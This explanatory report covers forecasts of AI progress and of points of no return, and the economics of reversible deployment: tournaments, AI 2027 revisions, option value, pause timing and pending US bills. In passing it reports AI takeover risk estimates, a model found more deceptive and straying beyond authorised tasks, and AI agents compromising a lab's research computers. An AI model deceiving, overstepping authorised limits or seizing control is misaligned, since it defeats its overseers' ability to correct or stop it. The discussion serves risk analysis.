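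Three drills would not be enough to date a tipping point, and the agency would also need to find out whether it could manage without the AI for more than a day. But it would at least measure recovery directly instead of inferring it from years of fluctuations. Nobody can run a drill for an event such as an AI system first escaping human control, so forecasts of such events depend mostly on judgement.

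## Forecasts by experts and their record

Forecasters without a long series of measurements have to rely on judgement. A person can weigh a test result, a rumour from a laboratory and the mood of a parliament together, which no calculation of variance can do. But the only way to test someone's judgement is to compare many of their forecasts with what happened.

A forecaster could predict when an AI model will be able to do hospital scheduling, when most hospitals will use one for it, or when hospitals will no longer be able to go back to scheduling without one. Forecasters often learn whether they were right about capability, because somebody publishes a test result. They learn less often about adoption, which takes surveys and years of waiting to measure, and hardly ever about when going back became impossible, because nothing visible has to happen on that day.

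### What forecasters expected in 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, with 172 questions and 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI or nuclear war. Others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. These are the average probabilities that participants had given to what AI went on to achieve:

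| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One surprise proves little, since an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. The four outcomes were also related. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four, so the participants made something closer to one large mistake than four. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

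The median forecasts of both superforecasters and experts were too high for at least one technology, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. The median superforecaster expected these machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes a year by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

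### Newer panels

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, is the institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, and people had solved one in 25 years. The median estimates were 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the one about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

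Panelists with high estimates had often cited a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind that the company and a team of mathematicians might solve one of the problems within a year and a half. The sceptics mostly ignored or dismissed it. The timing was off by only a couple of months, though a different company produced the solution.

Many sceptics also argued that nobody can receive the prize until at least two years after a solution appears, which makes September 2028 the earliest date for an award. These panelists may have been right about the prize but wrong about the mathematics, so a forecaster's score could depend on whether the question's resolution criteria require an award or only a solution.

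The panel has also underestimated AI over much shorter periods. METR measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, in hours of work for a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when a survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. The rise from 1.5 hours was 84% of the increase the median expert had expected over eight months.

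In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the date was 2050. To count as AGI, an AI would have to outperform a professional who is better than 90% of their colleagues in every desk job, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost.

A panel can vote on such a question when it can't be measured, but forecasts of a vote are easy to misread. Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reported that experts put 23% odds on rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would later judge that progress had been rapid. An expert who predicts a 23% share doesn't expect that view to win the vote. The institute that ran the survey had made the same mistake, and corrected its report and *Introducing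 LEAP* after readers complained.

### The revisions of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, has since revised its forecasts in both directions. Its earlier forecasts concern an "automated coder", an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than give it up.

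| Date | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than in the old model | AI would speed up research less before that point |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Coding agents improved faster than expected |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New estimates from programmers' speed and AI companies' revenue |
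| November 2026 | All the authors expected AI able to replace a company's entire research staff in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) announced the first of these changes, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced the second. Between the two, the authors clarified that they had never been confident of 2027 (Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises the clarification). Lifland's median for a similar milestone had been 2030 all along.

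*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts from how many times faster AI makes a programmer, subtracts one, and assumes that the result keeps doubling. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an automated coder at a speed-up of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which Anthropic's staff surveys suggested, gives November 2027. If the speed-up in August was 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible figure, a doubling time of 5 months gives spring 2030.

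The authors wrote in August that they felt somewhat more confident than before. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. METR's estimate was very uncertain, so the surprise may have been smaller than it looked. But several simpler extrapolations in the update also gave 2027 or 2028.

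It is reasonable to revise a forecast, but a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should have made it already. Good revisions should therefore be about as likely to go one way as the other. The last three all went the same way, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that the forecasters were reacting too slowly.

Much of the disagreement that remains comes from intuition. A member of the AI Futures Project said that, apart from the model's settings, the biggest difference with Kokotajlo over automated coders was probably one of "vibes". Dates from companies can be even harder to assess. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from Redwood Research, had to infer which capabilities the company meant by "powerful AI" before anyone could check the prediction, and it invited corrections.

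### How fast AI will spread

*My AI Opinions* defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than 3 years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than 10. Personal computers took about 20 years to reach most of the jobs where they were useful, and early AI has spread faster. The argument for a short gap is that a sufficiently capable AI could fit itself into a company's systems and train the staff, whereas companies needed technicians and security experts before they could use computers. The main argument for a long gap is that regulation could slow adoption.

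Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor et al. want people to look for ways to speed up these trials, so they do not regard the obstacles as fixed.

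The disagreement matters for reversibility because slow spread gives people time to correct mistakes. It is also hard to tell which side is right, because a median of ten years from a date that has not arrived can't be tested for a long time, and Kapoor and colleagues give no dates. LEAP's forecasts are easier to check. Its experts expect AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from 4.1%, or growth of about 34% a year for five years. They also expect AI-discovered drugs to account for 1.6% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2027 and 25% in 2040, a slow start that fits Kapoor and colleagues' example.

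The carbon-capture question in the 2022 tournament is one of the few forecasts of this kind whose outcome is known, and participants overestimated how fast the technology would spread. But machines that filter air have to be built one by one, so this result is weak evidence about how fast software spreads.

### Forecasts of losing control

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes their opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would be in control, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano gave numerical estimates of this risk elsewhere.

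| Forecast | Reported by | Could anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% for a takeover within a year | Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* | Partly; a takeover might be obvious, but its absence says little |
| Near 50% within three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps | EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) | Only if people agree on what counts as such steps |
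| 1 in 3 for AI able to overthrow the government within a year, without any slowing down | Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano* | Hardly; an AI can have the ability and never use it |

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of a takeover within a year at 1%, against Christiano's 10%. If no takeover happens that year, someone who thought the two equally credible beforehand should now favour the sceptic by only 99 to 90, because the sceptic had given that outcome 99% and Christiano had given it 90%. A takeover would favour Christiano by ten to one, but too late for the comparison to be of much use.

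In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views about long-run risks. We therefore cannot use their record of forecasting test scores to decide whose estimates of these larger risks to trust.

*My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that the point of no return will come within 10 years after AGI and a 25% chance that it will take more than 50 years, and calls these figures a "hand-wavey attempt" to combine others. Even a visible takeover would not show when the point of no return had passed, because it could have come years earlier. To score the forecast, someone would have to know whether an attempt to stop the AI on a given day would have worked, when nobody tried.

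People can sometimes disprove a claim that something is irreversible by reversing it. The Pentagon did roughly that when it replaced Claude sooner than many people had expected. Confirming such a claim is much harder, because when a system is never withdrawn, people may have been unable to withdraw it or may never have tried.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

As Jedlička pointed out, a forecast can defeat itself. If a warning of a 50% risk leads governments to act and cuts the risk to 10%, most likely nothing will happen and the forecaster will look foolish. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that could not handle the new year. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. The best evidence on whether they were right came from countries such as Italy, which had prepared less and also had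 few serious problems. A risk that affects the whole world at once will allow no such comparison.

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. A political slowdown would therefore not prove them wrong, but it would make them impossible to score. The forecasters themselves are calling for a pause, which would have the same effect.

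Repeated claims of a last chance do more damage. Suppose a listener is 80% sure that a campaigner is reliable, and expects "last chance" warnings to be wrong 20% of the time from a reliable campaigner and 80% of the time from an unreliable one. The listener's confidence falls to 50% after one false alarm and to about 6% after three. A fourth warning will probably have little effect, even if it is correct.

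Forecasters can avoid some of this by giving probabilities. If someone correctly estimates a 10% chance of disaster each year, there is still a 59% chance that five years will pass without one. But listeners tend to remember that the forecaster warned of disaster and forget the probability.

### Questions that someone could score

Forecasters could build a track record on reversibility by predicting smaller things. For example, if a benefits agency switches off its AI on 1 June 2028, will it be processing at least 90% of its usual number of claims within 90 days, with no more errors than usual? The question specifies the service, date, standard and time allowed, so nobody can argue about them afterwards.

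Ninety days is a plausible period to plan for. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon had told its bases to plan for that long without the electricity grid. Switching off a whole benefits service for a test would harm people who need the money, but the agency could test one regional office and keep the AI ready in case payments fell behind.

A government with 50 such services could have forecasters give a probability for each one, then test only five, picked by lottery. Because nobody would know the five in advance, managers could not prepare only those, and forecasters would have to take all 50 seriously.

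The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If two of the five services pass, a forecaster who gave each one an 80% chance scores (2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.64)/5 = 0.40, and one who gave each 40% scores 0.24. Five tests are too few to settle who is the better forecaster, since even if the true chance were 80%, two or fewer would pass about 6% of the time. Several years of tests would allow a more reliable comparison.

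The tests would also show a trend. If 90% of the services tested could manage without AI in 2028 and 70% in 2030, forecasters could predict when the figure would fall below half and later check whether they were right. A service that failed might hire more staff and pass the next time, so forecasters would also have to predict the government's response.

Other questions can use events that happen anyway. If a court or government orders an AI company before 2029 to withdraw a model, will the company do so within a week? Forecasters would cancel this question if nobody gave such an order. Another question could ask whether a public body that decides to change its AI supplier will finish by its own deadline. The forecasts would show whether people who make confident claims about what can still be undone are good at judging it, but they would not measure the chance that an AI system will resist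 being switched off.

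## Deciding when the threshold is unknown

Nobody can yet date a point of no return for AI, but governments and companies still have to decide what to deploy. They can start by comparing how much they would lose if each choice turned out to be wrong.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to let hospitals use a new AI system. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the system works well, which would be worth $100 million, and a 30% chance that it has a serious hidden fault, which would cost $150 million. The government could deploy the system now and let the hospitals dismiss the staff who do the work, which would make the decision irreversible. It could wait a year while researchers find out whether the fault exists, and lose a tenth of the benefit. Or it could deploy now but keep enough trained staff to go back to working without the system, so that a fault would cost $35 million in all.

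| Choice | Average value, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Deploy now with no way back | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25 |
| Wait a year, then deploy only if there is no fault | 0.7 × 90 = 63 |
| Deploy now with a way back | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 35 = 59.5 |

Being able to reverse the deployment adds $34.5 million to the value of deploying now, so the government should be willing to pay up to that much for it. Croy complained that Collingridge, who described the dilemma of control, gave developers no way to decide how much to spend on keeping decisions correctable. Developers can use this calculation to decide, but only if they can estimate the probability of a fault.

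### The value of an open choice

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. If the government waited a year and learned nothing, it would deploy the system anyway, for an average gain of 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 150 = $18 million. Learning the truth would raise the average gain to $63 million, so the information is worth $45 million. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and explains that it requires uncertainty, an irreversible commitment and an opportunity to learn. If the hospitals could reverse the deployment for $35 million, the same information would be worth only $10.5 million.

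The idea comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which considers whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that planners who replace an uncertain outcome with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. The government would make this mistake if it deployed now just because the average value of doing so, $25 million, was greater than zero.

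*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prospect of learning favours caution more widely than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to give up consumption in one year for more in another.

### When waiting loses its advantage

The hospitals may not wait. Suppose that during the year a rival might sell them a worse system, which would cost the country $20 million overall and shut out the better one. If the chance of this is *q*, waiting is worth 63 − 83*q*. Deploying now is worth 25 if there is no way back, which beats waiting once *q* exceeds 46%, and 59.5 if there is a way back, which beats waiting once *q* exceeds 4%.

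So the government has a fairly strong case against irreversible deployment but a weak one against reversible deployment. It should be careful about whose estimate of *q* it uses, because a company that wants to deploy has good reason to exaggerate the danger from its rivals. If two companies each expect the other to deploy first, neither will wait.

The test may also be unreliable. If it passes a faulty system with probability *f*, waiting is worth 63 − 45*f*, because the government loses $150 million when it deploys a faulty system that passed. Waiting is still better than deploying now with no way back unless the test passes more than 84% of faulty systems, but it is better than deploying now with a way back only if the test passes fewer than 8% of them.

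Moderate problems can add up. With a 30% chance that a rival deploys and a test that passes 30% of faulty systems, waiting is worth about $29 million, only slightly more than deploying immediately with no way to reverse the decision. The government can protect itself by keeping the staff as well as waiting. Then even a test that passed every faulty system would leave it with $52.5 million, provided no rival deployed first.

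An exit plan can fail too, as TSB's customers found when the bank changed computer systems. If the plan has only a 50% chance of working, deploying with it is worth $42 million instead of $59.5 million. An untested exit plan is therefore worth less than it appears on paper.

### How fast to deploy

The government could also introduce the system gradually. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every industry can switch to a technology that improves faster than the old one but might cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some industries cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, so more industries should switch, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

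In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be between one and five times an industry's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. A faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly in this case because its potential damage grows with its power. When the damage is small compared with the benefits, it should be adopted more quickly. Private companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

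These periods depend heavily on how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that evidence of danger arrives at the same rate however many industries use the technology. Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had made a similar assumption about wild land. AI also keeps changing. Ten years without evidence of danger from today's chatbots would reveal little about the safety of much more capable systems, so confidence might have to grow more slowly than in the model.

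Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumed instead that harm becomes visible only through use, and that the chance of noticing it equals the level of adoption as a fraction of full adoption. If people can reverse adoption, it is then best to adopt AI fully at once, unless harm is so likely that it is best not to adopt it at all. If they cannot, partial adoption may be best.

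Under this assumption, waiting teaches the government in the hospital example nothing and is worth only $18 million. Suppose it irreversibly deploys the system in a share *x* of the hospitals, watches for a year, and extends it to the rest if no fault appears. The average value is

18 + 52*x* − 45*x*².

This gives about $23 million for deploying in a tenth of the hospitals, $25 million for deploying in all of them, and $33 million for deploying in 58%, the best share. The pilot in a tenth of the hospitals does worse than deploying everywhere because it delays most of the benefit and misses nine in ten faults.

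But a pilot in a tenth of the hospitals that was certain to reveal any fault would be worth $59.2 million, almost as much as a reversible deployment in all of them. A government that can afford only a small pilot should therefore spend more on examining the results.

In practice, regulators learn both from waiting and from use, and they usually know less than the companies they regulate. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses this case for a technology that nobody can scale back. It recommends that the regulator cap how far a company can scale up the technology in each period, and change the cap as evidence comes in.

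The company in their model is more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gains. If it still chooses to go more slowly than the cap allows, it has probably learned something that would make society cautious too, so the regulator can leave it alone. They prove that the cap gives the best possible guarantee against the worst case, whatever the company learns. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. They do not settle what the cap should be, who should set it or how to enforce it.

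A cap can also be too strict too early. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the pause on giant AI experiments that an open letter had demanded in 2023 looked premature in hindsight. They reasoned that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that building them had taught people a great deal. A month later, AI agents compromised OpenAI's research computers. The incident shows how quickly a judgment of "no significant harm" can become outdated, though it hardly proves that a six-month pause in 2023 would have helped.

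### When delay is irreversible

If the hospital system would save lives, some patients who die during the year of testing would have lived had it been deployed, and the government cannot compensate them later. In the example, waiting loses a tenth of the benefit, and that tenth includes these deaths. If waiting lost more than 15% of the benefit, deploying now with a way back would be better than waiting. Without a way back, deploying now would be better only if waiting lost more than 64%.

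The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that it makes sense to pay extra to keep options open when the harm would be irreversible, but that precautions can cause irreversible losses as well. Every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, since nobody can get back an afternoon spent playing tennis. A regulator therefore has to ask how serious each loss is, not only whether it is irreversible.

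The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the argument about lost lives to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day. If people now have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could raise that to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, launching it immediately would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence raised the average to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

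These figures compare launching now with never launching. For someone who can choose when to launch, a year's delay means that about 2.5% of people die before the launch. If launching now has a 20% chance of killing everyone, about 2% of people die during the delay who would have survived an immediate launch. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the first year lowers it from 20% to 18%, so waiting that year saves about as many lives as it loses.

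*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best delay in this case at about eight months. The best delay is 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, and 3.9 years if research halves the risk every year. If research doesn't reduce the risk at all, the best choice is to launch immediately unless the risk is above 97%.

The delays are short largely because Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive today. Someone who also counts future generations would usually wait longer, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing, while a delay of a few decades would make little difference to most of them. Bostrom found in earlier work that, on that view, even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. The 2026 paper does not claim to settle which view is right or to support a particular policy.

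Its practical suggestion is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Safety researchers would make the fastest progress during that pause because they could study the real system. When they can also test the system, the best plan is a rule that depends on the test results instead of a fixed date. But as Bostrom notes, the tests help only if the people in charge would change their decision based on the results.

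The suggestion relies on people still being able to stop at the last stage. A developer can pause alone only until a competitor catches up, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. The pause may also come too late if the system has already helped to build its successor. But an earlier pause could move AI research into the military, make people less willing to pause again when it would be more useful, or turn into a permanent ban.

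### Why groups cross thresholds they want to avoid

A pause by several developers would require an agreement, and people find it harder to keep one if they don't know where the threshold is. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) by having 500 students in Germany play a game in groups of ten.

Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip earned 5 cents for each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than a certain threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students announced how many chips they would buy, but they didn't have to keep their word.

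Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. For the others, a computer picked it after the game, at random from a range the students knew.

| Threshold | Result for ten groups | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Eight avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four were certain to avoid it, and the others had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
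| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One group had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

Cooperation broke down where theory predicted. Suppose the threshold is between 145 and 155 chips and everyone else is doing their share to reach 155. Another €1 chip earns its buyer 5 cents, so it really costs 95 cents. It cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50, so the student gains by buying it. If the range is 140 to 160, the chip cuts the chance by only 5 percentage points, which is worth 75 cents, so each student does better by not buying it. Buying the chip stops being worthwhile when the range is wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Even with the widest range, the students as a group would have gained by buying enough chips to be safe.

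*Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) found in theory that uncertainty about the threshold usually prevents cooperation, while uncertainty about the severity of the catastrophe does not. If the same is true of AI, persuading companies that a loss of control would be terrible will not be enough to make them hold back. They would also need a good idea of where the danger starts, and forecasters are far from giving them one.

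The alternative is to change what each participant gains by cheating. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement like that of the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries outside the agreement. In their game, the fine per missing chip needed to make cooperation worthwhile was just over 20 cents when the range was 140 to 160, and just over 80 cents when it was 100 to 200.

An AI agreement could likewise punish companies for exceeding a limit that inspectors can measure, such as an amount of computing power, regardless of where the real threshold is. The students played only once and for small sums, whereas a few large AI companies deal with each other for years, which may help them cooperate. But the students all knew that there was a threshold, while AI companies don't agree that one exists.

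### Do current measures keep a way back?

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI could still release the model later, and in November it released a newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the delay was much shorter than the year in the hospital example.

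This worked because the tests found a problem and OpenAI acted on the results, which nobody outside the company could have forced it to do. Withholding a model from customers also doesn't stop a company's own staff from using it for research.

Lawmakers can give a law an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they renew it. The American ban on certain assault weapons, passed in 1994, ended after ten years because Congress did not renew it. The Patriot Act of 2001 set expiry dates for many of its surveillance powers, but in 2006 Congress made most of those powers permanent. An expiry date means lawmakers must vote to keep a law, but they may still be unwilling to give up the powers it grants.

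The effect of a sunset clause on AI would depend on what expires. If a pause expires, development resumes unless lawmakers renew the pause. This reduces the danger of a permanent ban, but the pause could end just when people need it. If a permission expires, use of the AI has to stop unless lawmakers renew the permission.

Suppose a law allows a benefits agency to use AI for three years, and the agency would need 18 months to replace it. Lawmakers would have to decide within the first 18 months whether to renew, because they could hardly refuse in the last month, when the agency would no longer have time to replace the AI. The law would preserve the option to stop using AI only if it set an early enough date for that decision and required the agency to keep the staff it would need for the replacement in the meantime.

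By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals that would let the US government block dangerous AI models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If officials are unsure and do nothing, the model stays off the market and they can still approve it later. But officials may fear blame for approving a dangerous model more than blame for delaying a useful one, so they may wait too long.

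A confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and which leaked in October, would have put the burden of proof on the government. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. When the threshold is unknown, that proof may not exist until it is too late to act. In the hospital example, a 30% chance of a fault gives the government good reason to wait, but the government could not prove to a court that the fault exists.

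Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, leaving more to the judgement of the regulator who decides what to block. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice a danger before release. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, like the cap Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, that would allow as much progress as three years at the old pace.

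Officials would also have to use any of these powers before a company published a model's weights, and they could not use them to stop a Chinese developer from publishing.
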